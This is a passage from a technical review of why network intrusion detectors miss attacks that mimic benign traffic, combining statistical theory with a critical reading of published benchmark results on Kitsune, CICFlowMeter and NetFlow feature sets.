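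A single reading still detects few attacks at a strict threshold, because the attack's values are at most ten times as probable in the attack as in benign traffic. A rule that flags 0.1% of benign readings can therefore catch at most 1% of the attack's. Five independent readings from the same client make the lack of variation obvious. A rule that flags clients whose five readings are all close to 30 ms can catch 99.9% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. To evade this rule, the attacker would have to imitate the spread of benign values as well as their average.

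A detector that looks only for extreme values would miss this attack every time, even though its measurements contain the evidence.

### Measurements that match one at a time

An attack can match benign traffic on each of two measurements but not on their joint distribution. Suppose the sizes of a client's requests and of the replies it receives each follow N(0,1) after rescaling, with a correlation of 0.9 in benign traffic. An attack draws the two sizes independently from N(0,1), so their correlation is 0. The total variation distance between benign and attack traffic is 0 for either measurement alone, and a detector that checks them separately does no better than chance.

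The difference between the two measured sizes can reveal the attack. In benign traffic, the sizes rise and fall together, so the standard deviation of their difference is only √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) = 0.45. In the attack, it is √2 = 1.41. A rule that flags any difference greater than 1.47 in either direction catches 29.8% of the attack traffic and flags 0.1% of benign traffic. A richer model helps here because the measurements already contain evidence that the simpler model doesn't use.

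*Feature Shift Detection* (2021) uses this kind of attack to test monitoring of sensor networks. The attacker replaces some sensors' readings with values that follow each sensor's usual distribution but are unrelated to the other sensors. The paper grades the difficulty of detection by the mutual information between the compromised and intact sensors, since the defender relies on predicting one from the other. For two jointly Gaussian measurements with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.83 when ρ is 0.9 but only 0.005 when ρ is 0.1. If benign measurements barely depend on one another, an attacker who matches each one's distribution separately has nearly matched their joint distribution.

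### Order and rhythm

Summary statistics also discard the order of events. The earlier benign client's gaps alternate between 70 and 130 ms, and an attack could use the same gaps in random order. Over 20 gaps, ten of each length, both flows have the same mean and jitter, so a detector that records only those two values cannot distinguish them.

A detector that records the sequence can. There are 184,756 ways to arrange the 20 gaps, and only two of them alternate perfectly, so the attack would look benign about once in 92,000 flows. The data processing inequality explains the difference. The mean and jitter are functions of the sequence, so the sequence must contain at least as much evidence as they do, and in this case it contains far more. (Kitsune's fading totals preserve some trace of the order.)

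A sequence model therefore has an advantage only if it receives the packet sequence. It cannot learn the order of packets from their mean and jitter alone. If it receives the size and time of every packet but not the headers, it can learn patterns in size and timing, but it still cannot detect an attack that differs from normal traffic only in the TCP window.

### Small differences add up

A difference too small to notice in one reading can become clear over many. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a convenient measure of how quickly this happens. With q and p as the benign and attack probabilities of a measurement z, it is:

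- D = Σ q(z) × ln(q(z) / p(z))

Unlike total variation, KL divergence simply adds up over independent readings, so n readings have a divergence of nD. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance:

- TV over n readings ≤ √(nD / 2)

Suppose an attack raises average jitter by 0.5 ms, a tenth of the benign standard deviation. If benign and attack jitter both follow bell curves of equal width, with means δ standard deviations apart, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is D = δ²/2. Here δ = 0.1, so D = 0.005.

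| Independent readings | Total KL divergence | Pinsker's limit on TV | Actual TV | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.14% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.8% |
| 900 | 4.5 | above 1, so no limit | 0.87 | 46.4% |
| 2,500 | 12.5 | above 1, so no limit | 0.99 | 97.2% |

Averaging 100 readings reduces the random variation to a tenth, so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations becomes as easy to detect as a shift of 1 in a single reading. This is why the second and third rows repeat the results for N(1,1) and N(3,1). Bash and colleagues also cite the Chernoff–Stein lemma, by which the lowest achievable miss rate at a fixed false positive rate falls roughly as e^(−nD) when the number of readings, n, is very large. With D = 0.005, about every 460 additional readings eventually cut the miss rate tenfold.

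An attacker who wants to stay hidden for longer has to imitate normal traffic more closely. To keep the total variation distance below 0.05 over 2,500 readings, the attacker would have to reduce the shift in jitter from 0.5 ms to about 0.01 ms. If the match is exact, D is 0, and no number of independent readings will reveal the attack.

The readings in the table are independent, but successive packets in a flow seldom are. When the network is congested, for example, many gaps between packets in a row are long, so 2,500 gaps may provide no more evidence than a few hundred independent ones. The detector also has to combine the right readings, which come from different sources in a distributed attack.

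Tavakkoli and colleagues tested accumulation on simulated reconnaissance, in which between 10 and 10,000 client identities each send three ordinary-looking requests and together map out a service. Their detector divides the traffic into short windows. For each window t it computes Λₜ, the logarithm of the ratio between the window's probability under a model of attacks and under a model of benign traffic. A method called CUSUM keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

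- Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Λₜ)

When it judged each window separately, the detector found 21.1% of the attacks and raised one false alarm in 160 benign runs. With the running total, it found 36.1% and raised two false alarms. A variant that accumulates a mixture of three scores was ineffective with 10 or 100 identities, but found 31.4% of attacks with 1,000 and 85.7% with 10,000. It raised no false alarms in the 40 benign runs with 10,000 identities, though 40 runs are far too few to establish a rate as low as 0.1%.

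More traffic did not always help the plain running total, which detected 52.9% of attacks with 100 identities, 34.3% with 1,000 and 57.1% with 10,000. Evidence accumulates in the total only if Λₜ is positive on average during an attack. If the detector estimated its model of attacks from a different kind of attack, Λₜ may be negative on average, and the total keeps returning to zero.

### Detectors that have never seen an attack

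The best rule flags the measurements with the highest ratio of p to q. An anomaly detector can learn q from benign traffic, but it has no attack examples from which to learn p. Even with a perfect model of benign traffic, it can therefore do far worse than the best rule. A supervised detector does have attack examples, but a new variant may have a different p.

q and the desired false positive rate do not determine which values to flag. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) points out that there are infinitely many ways to mark off 95% of a bell curve as normal. The table shows four of these ways and the share each would catch of two attacks from the earlier examples.

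| Values flagged (5% of benign traffic) | Attack at N(3,1) | Attack at N(0, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 5% | 91.2% | 0% |
| Highest 2.5% and lowest 2.5% | 85.1% | 0% |
| Lowest 5% | almost 0% | 0% |
| The 5% closest to the mean | 0.06% | 46.9% |

Detectors usually flag values where benign traffic has low probability density, which for a bell curve means both tails. This rule works well against the first attack but not at all against the second, whose values stay where the density is highest.

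Whether a value has a low density also depends on which quantity is measured. Suppose the average gap between a benign client's packets is equally likely to be anything from 0.01 to 1 second. All these clients have the same density when measured by gap. When measured by packet rate, which is 1 divided by the gap, a client that sends 100 packets a second has a density 10,000 times lower than one that sends one packet a second. A detector that flags low density would therefore rank the faster client as more anomalous if it used packet rate but not if it used the gap, even though the traffic is the same.

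Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any continuous distribution that meets mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can give every point almost any density one chooses. A perfect density model could therefore rank the most normal points as the most anomalous. But such a change doesn't affect the total variation distance between two distributions, because it loses no information and the data processing inequality applies in both directions.

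In practice, detectors also have to estimate the density, which takes a lot of data when there are many measurements. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) describes simpler methods that avoid this problem, such as scoring each point by its distance from the mean of the training data. These methods can discard evidence in the measurements. In the example of request and reply sizes, the points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are equally far from the mean, but if the two sizes have a correlation of 0.9, the density of benign traffic is nearly two billion times lower at the second point.

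*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that no method can be guaranteed to learn to detect unfamiliar data under all distributions, though success is possible under certain conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that detection without errors is impossible in general if the familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. An anomaly detector therefore needs some assumption, stated or not, about what attacks look like.

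Flagging low-density points implicitly assumes that attacks are spread evenly over the feature space. If they are, this is the best rule, because p is constant and the ratio p/q is highest where q is lowest. Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the assumption explicit by choosing a background distribution for anomalies and scoring each point by the ratio of the two densities. This ratio does not depend on the units, but how well it detects attacks depends on how closely the chosen distribution matches them. An even spread is a poor guess for mimicry attacks, which concentrate where benign traffic is most common.

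## What happened when detectors met attacks that look normal?

How much the limits in the last section matter in practice depends on how closely real attacks resemble benign traffic. Guo and colleagues published the most detailed controlled test in June 2025 and revised it in June 2026. They ran the same models on several feature spaces so they could trace differences in detection to the features. The *KNOWML* manuscript dates from between the two versions, and some scores differ among the three.

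### How the test worked

Guo and colleagues compared Kitsune's measurements, CICFlowMeter's measurements, and a NetFlow-based set that follows Sarhan and colleagues. They also built a fourth set from knowledge of attack tools. Much published work depends on CICFlowMeter, and Wu (2026), in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, calls its feature set the de facto standard in flow-based research.

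They tested each set with a Gaussian mixture, Kitsune's ensemble of small autoencoders, and a single denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input from a copy with added noise. They also wanted to include Whisper, a detector that analyses traffic by frequency, but left it out because they could not reproduce its published results. In their tests, Whisper detected almost no attacks, even at a 10% false positive rate.

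The models learned only from the benign traffic in two public datasets. CICIoT2023 covers household and other connected devices. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IoT Dataset 2023* page describes a network of 105 devices, in which some devices launched all the attacks against others. CIC-IDS2017 imitates a small company network, and Guo and colleagues used the labels corrected by Engelen and colleagues. They divided the benign traffic in chronological order, with 80% for training, 10% for setting the threshold and 10% for testing.

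The attacks belong to three families: denial of service through TCP, denial of service through web requests (HTTP), and password guessing against SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. Researchers have studied all three for years, so obscurity does not explain why a detector would miss them.

Some variants came with the datasets. Guo and colleagues describe nine more as newly collected, but they simulated four of these, including Nkiller2, by altering recorded benign traffic. The other five are live web attacks launched between two laboratory machines with a tool called Fiberfox. According to the *KNOWML* manuscript, outside collaborators also supplied recordings of SSH password guessing. No attacker studied the detector and adapted to it in any of these cases. The study therefore tests attacks that look normal by their nature or because a common tool makes them look normal, which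 is a milder threat than the one Wagner and Soto considered.

Guo and colleagues searched for good settings for each model, trying 14 combinations for the Gaussian mixture, 72 for the single autoencoder and 8 for the ensemble. They tested every combination at false positive limits of 0%, 0.01% and 0.1%. (They count 3,384 experiments. With four feature spaces, 94 combinations and three limits, the product is 1,128, and they seem to have multiplied by the number of models a second time.)

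The search for settings used attacks, although training did not. In the June 2025 version, Guo and colleagues mark the attacks they used for tuning, which include GoldenEye, Slowloris, Slowhttptest and several distributed floods. They kept Nkiller2 and the Fiberfox attacks for the final test. A detector that fails on Slowhttptest has therefore failed on an attack used to choose its settings.

### Tightening the false-alarm limit

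GoldenEye and Hulk flood web servers with requests, varying the text to look like ordinary visitors. They are standard test cases, and detectors usually do well on them. The table shows the true positive rates on CIC-IDS2017 under a loose and a strict false-alarm limit.

| False positive limit | Gaussian mixture, GoldenEye | Gaussian mixture, Hulk | Ensemble, GoldenEye | Ensemble, Hulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
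| 10% | 93.38% | 93.72% | 72.62% | 57.15% |
| 0.1% | 17.59% | 10.15% | 63.87% | 38.94% |

Under the loose limit, the Gaussian mixture flagged 11.02% of benign test traffic, too much for a working network, although it looks like by far the better detector there. Under the 0.1% limit, it misses more than four-fifths of GoldenEye. A threshold that avoids flagging harmless file transfers and video streams also fails to flag much of the flood.

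These figures almost certainly come from CICFlowMeter's measurements, although Guo and colleagues say in the June 2026 version that they used Kitsune's. The F1 scores reported alongside the detection rates, such as 29.90% for the Gaussian mixture on GoldenEye, are identical to the scores for CICFlowMeter in their main results. In the *KNOWML* manuscript, they explain the same table by saying that the CIC-IDS2017 feature set, which CICFlowMeter produces, lacks web-protocol measurements. On Kitsune's own measurements, the ensemble scored 0% on GoldenEye.

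The result is a warning about loose limits whichever feature space it describes. It is weaker evidence that the measurements lack information, because the ensemble still caught 63.87% of GoldenEye at 0.1%, apparently using the same measurements. At least that much of the attack was detectable, but the Gaussian mixture missed it.

### Slow attacks and password guessing

Kitsune's ensemble does very well on attacks that send a lot of traffic. Its F1 score is 97.48% on a web flood from a single source in CICIoT2023. The next table compares this with the ensemble's scores on attacks that need much less traffic. All the scores use a false positive limit of 0.1%.

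| Attack | NetFlow-based set | CICFlowMeter | Kitsune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web flood, one source | 69.05% | 2.56% | 97.48% |
| Fiberfox AVB | 0.42% | 0% | 0% |
| Fiberfox BYPASS | 0% | 0% | 0.30% |
| Slowhttptest | 0% | 2.81% | 0% |
| Slowloris, one source | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Slowloris, distributed | 3.02% | 0.01% | 51.98% |
| SSH guessing, many connections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SSH guessing, one connection | 0% | 0% | 0% |

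AVB leaves long pauses between its requests, and BYPASS reads the server's replies as a browser would. Slowhttptest, like Slowloris, keeps a web server's connections occupied. All four can exhaust a server without a flood's surge in packets. The 51.98% on distributed Slowloris is an exception even among results based on Kitsune's measurements, since the other two models scored below 0.4% with the same measurements.

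In the SSH attack, the guesses are spread over many connections, and each attempt on its own looks like a short, ordinary session. The two flow-based sets describe one connection at a time, and none of the three feature spaces counts failed logins or new connections. This helps explain the SSH results, which are surprising at first because a person reading the server's log would see a long run of failed logins.

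The Fiberfox tests may be flawed because the benign and attack traffic came from different networks. Guo and colleagues trained on a public dataset and tested on traffic recorded between a MacBook and a Dell PC. Operating systems choose different header values, and networks differ in delay, so a detector might flag the recordings because of these differences rather than the attacks, which would make the attacks look easier to detect than they are.

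Three other Fiberfox attacks all scored above 99.9% with Kitsune's ensemble. Unfamiliar machines probably didn't cause those alarms, because AVB and BYPASS were recorded on the same two machines and scored only 0% and 0.30%. The evidence is weaker for the NetFlow-based feature set, where AVB scored 0.42% with the ensemble but 96.22% with the Gaussian mixture. That set includes time to live and other header values that depend on the machine, so the machines may have caused the higher score. The study's own feature space also measures header fields and may have the same problem. Recording ordinary browsing between the two machines and counting the false alarms would show whether the machines alone trigger them.

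In the *KNOWML* manuscript, Guo and colleagues chose the lowest false positive rate at which a detector still caught 90% of the tuning attacks. A detector that catches floods easily can meet this target with a very strict threshold, which then makes it miss subtler attacks. On benign test traffic from CICIoT2023, the ensemble wrongly flagged 0.003% with Kitsune's measurements and 0.132% with CICFlowMeter's, 44 times as much. Some of Kitsune's zero scores on that network might have become small positive scores at the full 0.1% false positive rate.

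This cannot explain the failures on CIC-IDS2017. Kitsune's false positive rate there was 0.197%, about twice the intended limit, yet it scored 0% on Slowhttptest, single-source Slowloris and GoldenEye. Flagging packets at random at that rate would catch about 0.2% of an attack's packets. These three are the firmest negative results in the study because the attacks were live and aimed at real servers, the benign traffic came from the same dataset, and the threshold made detection easier than intended.

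### Nkiller2 and the TCP window

All three models scored 0% on Nkiller2 in CICIoT2023 when they used Kitsune's measurements or the NetFlow-based set, but between 77.92% and 86.96% when they used CICFlowMeter's. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference between CICFlowMeter and Kitsune to the TCP window, which the attack manipulates and which CICFlowMeter measures but Kitsune does not. This explanation is plausible and fits the theory well, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the scores suggest.

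They describe Nkiller2 as leaving packet sizes, the gaps between packets and throughput unchanged, but their simulation sent packets at 2.2 times the benign rate. They chose this rate to show that detectors would miss such attacks even when traffic increased. However, the average gap between packets must then shrink by more than half, so Kitsune would record different numbers for the attack. The benign client from the earlier worked example would go from 10 packets a second to 22, and its packet weight in Kitsune would rise from about 15 to about 32.

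The detector evidently did not flag those numbers as unusual, presumably because benign devices on the network vary by more than a factor of two. So the 0% reflects an attack hidden within normal variation, not an exact match with normal traffic, which no model can detect better than chance. A result from the June 2025 version also supports this. On the CIC-IDS2017 network, the single autoencoder with Kitsune's measurements scored 9.80% on Nkiller2, which is low but far above chance.

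Guo and colleagues plot the attack and benign traffic along the first principal component of Kitsune's measurements, the direction in which the data vary most, and offer the graph as further evidence that the two coincide. But traffic that overlaps along one direction could still be separable along another, as the example of request and reply sizes showed.

The simulated attack also had no effect on a server, because Guo and colleagues altered a recording. A live Nkiller2 attack would delay the server's replies, which could change Kitsune's measurements. The doubled rate makes the simulated attack easier to detect than a true imitation, but the lack of any effect on the server makes it harder to detect. The published scores don't show which difference matters more.

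CICFlowMeter's success against Nkiller2 is questionable because its scores match those for low-rate TCP, another simulated attack, to four decimal places with all three models. Low-rate TCP sends short bursts that interfere with how TCP recovers from lost packets. In *KNOWML*, Guo and colleagues attribute one success to the window measurements and the other to counts of the packets that open connections. Detections based on such different measurements are unlikely to produce such closely matching scores. The recordings do differ, because the study's own features produce different scores for them. Someone may have copied a row by mistake, or CICFlowMeter's detectors may have reacted to something the two simulations share.

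The scores also suggest a very small sample. An F1 score can be written directly in terms of the counts:

- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The June 2025 version gives six Nkiller2 scores for CICFlowMeter across the two networks. Each equals 60 divided by a whole number, which is consistent with 30 correctly flagged flows.

| Network | Model | F1 score | As a fraction | Errors (FP + FN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
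| CICIoT2023 | Gaussian mixture | 86.96% | 60/69 | 9 |
| CICIoT2023 | Single autoencoder | 77.92% | 60/77 | 17 |
| CICIoT2023 | Ensemble | 84.51% | 60/71 | 11 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Gaussian mixture | 56.60% | 60/106 | 46 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Single autoencoder | 21.82% | 60/275 | 215 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Ensemble | 68.97% | 60/87 | 27 |

Larger counts could round to the same percentages, so these fractions may be wrong. If they are right, the best and worst models on CICIoT2023 differ by only eight errors. The constant 30 would also mean that every model caught the same number of attack flows, perhaps all of them, and that the scores differ mainly because of false alarms.

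The NetFlow-based set further complicates the explanation. The list by Sarhan and colleagues includes the largest TCP window in each direction, yet detectors using Guo and colleagues' version of the set found nothing. Their version may lack those two fields, or the largest window may not reflect a later drop in window size. Rerunning the detectors without CICFlowMeter's window measurements would show how much those measurements contribute to detection.

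### Distributed floods

The ensemble's scores on distributed floods vary widely with the feature space it uses. Guo and colleagues show that packet rates during these attacks in CICIoT2023 are far above benign rates, which should make them easy to detect, since all three feature spaces include some measure of rate. When many machines flood a target with packets that close TCP connections (an RST/FIN flood), the ensemble scores 99.50% with Kitsune's measurements and 0% with either of the others. On a flood of packets carrying data and acknowledgements (PSH/ACK), it scores 98.31% with Kitsune's measurements, 0.78% with CICFlowMeter's and 0% with the NetFlow-based set.

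They attribute the difference to aggregation, since Kitsune keeps totals for each source and the flow-based sets do not. In their graph of the RST/FIN flood, single connections stay below the alarm threshold, but the total arriving at the victim shows obvious bursts.

The other results only partly fit this explanation. In the table, SYN packets open a connection, and fragmented ACK packets are acknowledgements split into pieces.

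| Flood | NetFlow-based set, ensemble | CICFlowMeter, ensemble | Kitsune, ensemble | CICFlowMeter, Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN, one source | 9.30% | 0% | 99.90% | 1.46% |
| TCP, one source | 33.57% | 0% | 99.88% | 75.09% |
| SYN, distributed | 0% | 0% | 98.73% | 90.99% |
| TCP, distributed | 0% | 0% | 99.86% | 0% |
| RST/FIN, distributed | 0% | 0% | 99.50% | 70.57% |
| Fragmented ACK, distributed | 98.02% | 82.37% | 94.76% | 85.34% |

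With a Gaussian mixture, CICFlowMeter scores 70.57% on the same RST/FIN flood and 90.99% on the distributed SYN flood. Its measurements of single flows must therefore contain a good deal of information about these attacks that the ensemble did not use.

The flow-based sets also do badly on floods from a single source, probably because one machine can open many connections. If it uses a new port for each packet, every packet becomes a separate flow, and a flow with one packet has no meaningful rate. In that case, the traffic has to be aggregated across connections from the same machine, which Kitsune does and the flow-based sets don't.

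The clearest exception is the distributed flood of fragmented ACK packets, which both flow-based sets detect well. Guo and colleagues attribute these sets' high scores on distributed attacks to the traffic coming from few source addresses, which made it resemble an attack from one machine. That may be right, but the NetFlow-based set scored only 9.30% on the SYN flood and 33.57% on the TCP flood that did come from one machine.

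Kitsune's near-perfect scores also have a limit, because its totals for each source are high only if that source sends a lot, and this dataset had few attackers. The network has only 105 devices, so in a flood of 10,000 packets a second, each attacker would have to send at least 96 a second on average. A large botnet could produce the same flood with 10,000 machines sending one packet a second each.

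The comparison between feature spaces also mixes two units. According to the *KNOWML* manuscript, Guo and colleagues scored Kitsune by packets and the flow-based sets by flows. Suppose an attack consists of one connection with 9,900 packets and 100 connections with one packet each. A detector that catches only the large connection has a detection rate of 99% by packets but about 1% by flows. A 0.1% false positive rate also allows more false alarms when counted by packets, because a network carries many more packets than flows. The difference in units alone would not explain the gap between 99.50% and 0% in most cases, but smaller differences between Kitsune and the other two sets may mean little.

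### Scores that changed between versions

Several of Kitsune's results differ between the June 2025 version and the *KNOWML* manuscript. With a Gaussian mixture, its score on Hulk rose from 0% to 76.37%, and its score on one of the Fiberfox attacks fell from 82.42% to 26.37%. With the single autoencoder, its score on Hulk fell from 90.32% to 63.17%. The Gaussian mixture originally scored 91.73% on the single-source web flood and 0.10% on the SYN flood. The manuscript reverses these two scores, which looks like a correction of swapped rows.

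Guo and colleagues found a fault in Kitsune's published code. The code faded old values twice when it updated the covariance between the two directions of a conversation, which also slowed the program as traffic grew. They corrected the fault and tested the code on Kitsune's original Mirai recording, where detection rose from 87.3% to 87.9% without false alarms. That change is too small to explain the large swings, although the correction could have a greater effect on other attacks.

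Kitsune's ensemble has the same scores in the June 2025 version and the manuscript, including the zeros on AVB, Slowhttptest and single-source Slowloris. Conclusions that depend on the Gaussian mixture with Kitsune's measurements are much less reliable. Guo and colleagues' public repository contains only a notice that they will release the code soon, so outsiders cannot check the code for the cause.

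## Do more complex models or newer training methods close the gap?

A better model can help only where attack and benign traffic have different measurements. In those cases, the choice of model can decide whether a detector catches nearly all of an attack or none of it. Guo and colleagues conclude from their tests on distributed floods that "ML-model type and complexity play no major role", but their own scores partly contradict this.

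### Three ways to model normal traffic

Each of the three models in the study has a different way of scoring how unusual a point is. The Gaussian mixture computes the density of benign traffic at a point x as a weighted sum of bell curves:

- p(x) = Σ πₖ × N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here πₖ is the weight of curve k, μₖ is its centre and Σₖ describes its width in each direction. Guo and colleagues tried between 3 and 40 curves, giving each curve either a separate width for every measurement or a single width for all of them. In both cases the curves can't tilt to follow a correlation between two measurements, so the mixture can represent a correlation only by placing several curves along it.

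The denoising autoencoder's middle layer has 10% to 50% as many neurons as there are measurements. The ensemble is Kitsune's combination of small autoencoders and a final one.

Guo and colleagues treat the ensemble as the most complex of the three models, but it is not necessarily the largest. With 100 measurements, and middle layers half the size of their inputs, the single autoencoder has 5,000 connections into its middle layer. Ten small autoencoders that each take ten measurements have 500 in total, and the ensemble's final autoencoder adds 50. The study therefore compares ways of modelling normal traffic more than it compares model sizes.

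Any of these designs can perform best, depending on where the attack lies. Suppose benign devices form two clusters, around (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both measurements. An attack at (0.5, 0.5) falls between them. An autoencoder that has learned only that the two measurements are equal reconstructs this point perfectly and misses the attack. A mixture with one curve on each cluster can detect it, because the density at that point is less than a quadrillionth of the density at either centre.

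The mixture can do worse than an autoencoder in the earlier example, where request and reply sizes have a correlation of 0.9 in benign traffic. A mixture with a single untilted curve gives the points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) the same density. An autoencoder that has learned the sizes are usually about equal reconstructs (1.5, 1.5) exactly but turns (1.5, −1.5) into (0, 0), an error of 1.5.

### The same measurements with different models

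The table gives the average F1 scores on eight non-throughput attacks in the June 2025 version, with a false positive limit of 0.1%.

| Feature space | Gaussian mixture | Single autoencoder | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetFlow-based set | 22.49% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| CICFlowMeter | 10.90% | 20.69% | 10.92% |
| Kitsune | 3.48% | 0.10% | 6.54% |

A different model does best in each feature space, so there is no general ranking. All nine averages are low. The same three models average between 91.70% and 93.83% with the feature space that Guo and colleagues built themselves, so changing the feature space made far more difference than changing the model.

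Several of the averages each come mostly from one attack. With Kitsune's measurements, Fiberfox BYPASS accounts for nearly all of the mixture's 3.48%, and distributed Slowloris for nearly all of the ensemble's 6.54%. No model scored above 0.3% on the other six attacks. These six are the study's best support for the claim that a different model does not help, because three quite different definitions of "unusual" all failed on them.

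With CICFlowMeter's measurements, much of each average comes from the simulated low-rate TCP attack. Its scores are doubtful because they duplicate those for Nkiller2. Without the low-rate attack, the mixture and the ensemble average below 0.5%, while the single autoencoder still averages 12.5%.

Scores on individual attacks vary much more between models:

| Attack | Feature space | Gaussian mixture | Single autoencoder | Ensemble |
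|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiberfox AVB | NetFlow-based set | 96.22% | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| SSH guessing, one connection | NetFlow-based set | 41.75% | 0% | 0% |
| SYN flood, distributed | CICFlowMeter | 90.99% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Fiberfox BYPASS | CICFlowMeter | 0% | 55.09% | 0% |
| Fiberfox STRESS | CICFlowMeter | 24.92% | 99.14% | 99.30% |
| GoldenEye | CICFlowMeter | 29.90% | 43.76% | 77.92% |

A high score from any one model shows that the measurements contain evidence of the attack. If R is the true positive rate, the F1 score cannot exceed 2R / (1 + R), so an F1 score of 96.22% on AVB requires R to be at least 92.7%. With a false positive rate near 0.1%, the total variation distance between the attack's measurements and benign ones must then be at least about 0.93 in this test. Both neural models used the same measurements and missed almost all of the attack traffic, so the misses were due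 to the models rather than the measurements.

The unfamiliar machines in the Fiberfox recordings do not explain the 96.22% on their own, because the mixture scored only 22.03% on Fiberfox GET with the same measurements and the same two machines.

The ranking is reversed on Fiberfox GET with Kitsune's measurements, where the mixture scores 0.6% and the ensemble 99.97% in the June 2026 version. In the version from a year earlier, the mixture scored 67.40%. This is one of several large changes in its results with these measurements, but the ensemble is well ahead in both versions.

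Simpler models also do better in other tests. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) compared a random forest with two neural networks, an LSTM, which is designed for sequences, and a CNN, which looks for local patterns. The forest recognised 96.7% of UDP floods, the LSTM 51.8% and the CNN 34.3%, although all three had an overall accuracy above 99%. The paper suggests that the floods' measurements overlap with those of other traffic, but any overlap was small enough for the forest to separate most of the floods.

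### Contrastive learning

Guo and colleagues also tested two newer training methods. One is contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar inputs similar representations, meaning the lists of numbers it computes from them, and to give different inputs different ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AOC-IDS*, apply it to an autoencoder that starts from a small set of labelled traffic, including attacks. For two normal examples i and j, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

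- Lᵢⱼ = −log( e^(h(i,j)/τ) / (e^(h(i,j)/τ) + S) )

The function h is the cosine similarity of two representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. S is the sum of e^(h/τ) over every pair of one normal example and one attack. Training therefore pulls normal examples together and pushes every attack away from all of them. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.02, which makes the loss very sensitive to small changes in similarity. For example, raising h from 0.90 to 0.95 multiplies e^(h/τ) by about 12.

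To classify traffic, AOC-IDS measures how similar each training example is to the average normal representation. It fits two bell curves to these similarities, one for normal traffic and one for attacks, and labels a new input according to which curve makes its similarity more probable. The encoder and decoder each produce a label, and AOC-IDS uses the one with higher confidence.

AOC-IDS then adds the new inputs to its training set with its own labels and retrains at intervals. Before retraining, it randomly flips 5% or 20% of the new labels, depending on the dataset, so that its labeling mistakes do not all bias the model in the same direction.

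Zhang and colleagues report that AOC-IDS achieved an F1 score of 90.81% on NSL-KDD, a standard benchmark, and detected more than 91% of attacks of types that were absent from training. But their precision and recall figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2,000 of the 9,711 normal test records, a false positive rate of roughly 21%. The same calculation gives a rate of about 11% on UNSW-NB15. AOC-IDS had an F1 score of 90.14% on that dataset, less than a point above the 89.26% of XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees.

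In the June 2026 tests by Guo and colleagues, AOC-IDS scored below 17% F1 on all six attack variants, including 0% on three of them.

### Incremental learning

The other method, Trident, uses incremental learning, which lets a detector learn new classes of traffic without retraining on all the classes it has already learned. According to *MULTI-LF* (2025), Trident gives each known class an independent learner. One module profiles the traffic of each class, another sets the threshold beyond which a sample counts as an outlier, and a third groups unfamiliar traffic into clusters that can become new classes.

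Trident reached F1 scores of 79.5% to 97.4% on three of the six variants, far above AOC-IDS, but it flagged 20.67% of benign traffic. If one flow in a thousand were malicious and Trident caught all the malicious flows, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real, and its F1 score would be below 1%. Its high scores depend on test data with a much larger share of attacks.

Trident also scored 0% on the other three variants. This is worse than chance, since a detector that flagged 20.67% of all traffic at random would catch about a fifth of any attack. It also means that Trident's measurements of these attacks follow a different distribution from its measurements of benign traffic. All the attack samples fell in a region that excludes a fifth of benign samples, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.2. Like the earlier attack whose jitter always stayed close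 to 30 ms, these attacks differ from benign traffic in a way that a method that looks for outliers cannot use.

### Four architectures with the same ceiling

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) compares four supervised models on 3.6 million flows from a network of connected devices. Two of the models, a random forest and LightGBM, combine decision trees. LightGBM adds its trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. The other two are a neural network and a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted measurements. Roy and Minu kept entire attack recordings out of training and used them for testing.

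All four models received the same 55 measurements of volume, packet size, timing and TCP flags. The table shows the share of each attack that each model caught, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 99.94% | 99.96% | 99.89% | 94.01% |
| Password guessing | 92.75% | 98.41% | 66.03% | 28.82% |
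| MQTT injection | 88.56% | 88.84% | 86.47% | 45.90% |
| ARP spoofing | 35.66% | 35.66% | 35.52% | 35.48% |
| DNS beaconing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In ARP spoofing, an attacker poses as another device on the local network and intercepts its traffic. The intercepted flows look much like ordinary local communication, and all four models stopped near 35.6%. DNS beaconing hides contact with an attacker's server among ordinary lookups of internet names, and no model caught any of it. (MQTT is a messaging protocol for connected devices.)

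Roy and Minu conclude that the measurements, not the model's complexity, limit performance. LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network have nearly identical overall scores, between 92.55% and 92.59%. But these scores combine all attacks, and password guessing accounts for only 223 of the dataset's 741,907 attack flows. Detection of that attack ranges from 28.82% to 98.41% with the same measurements.

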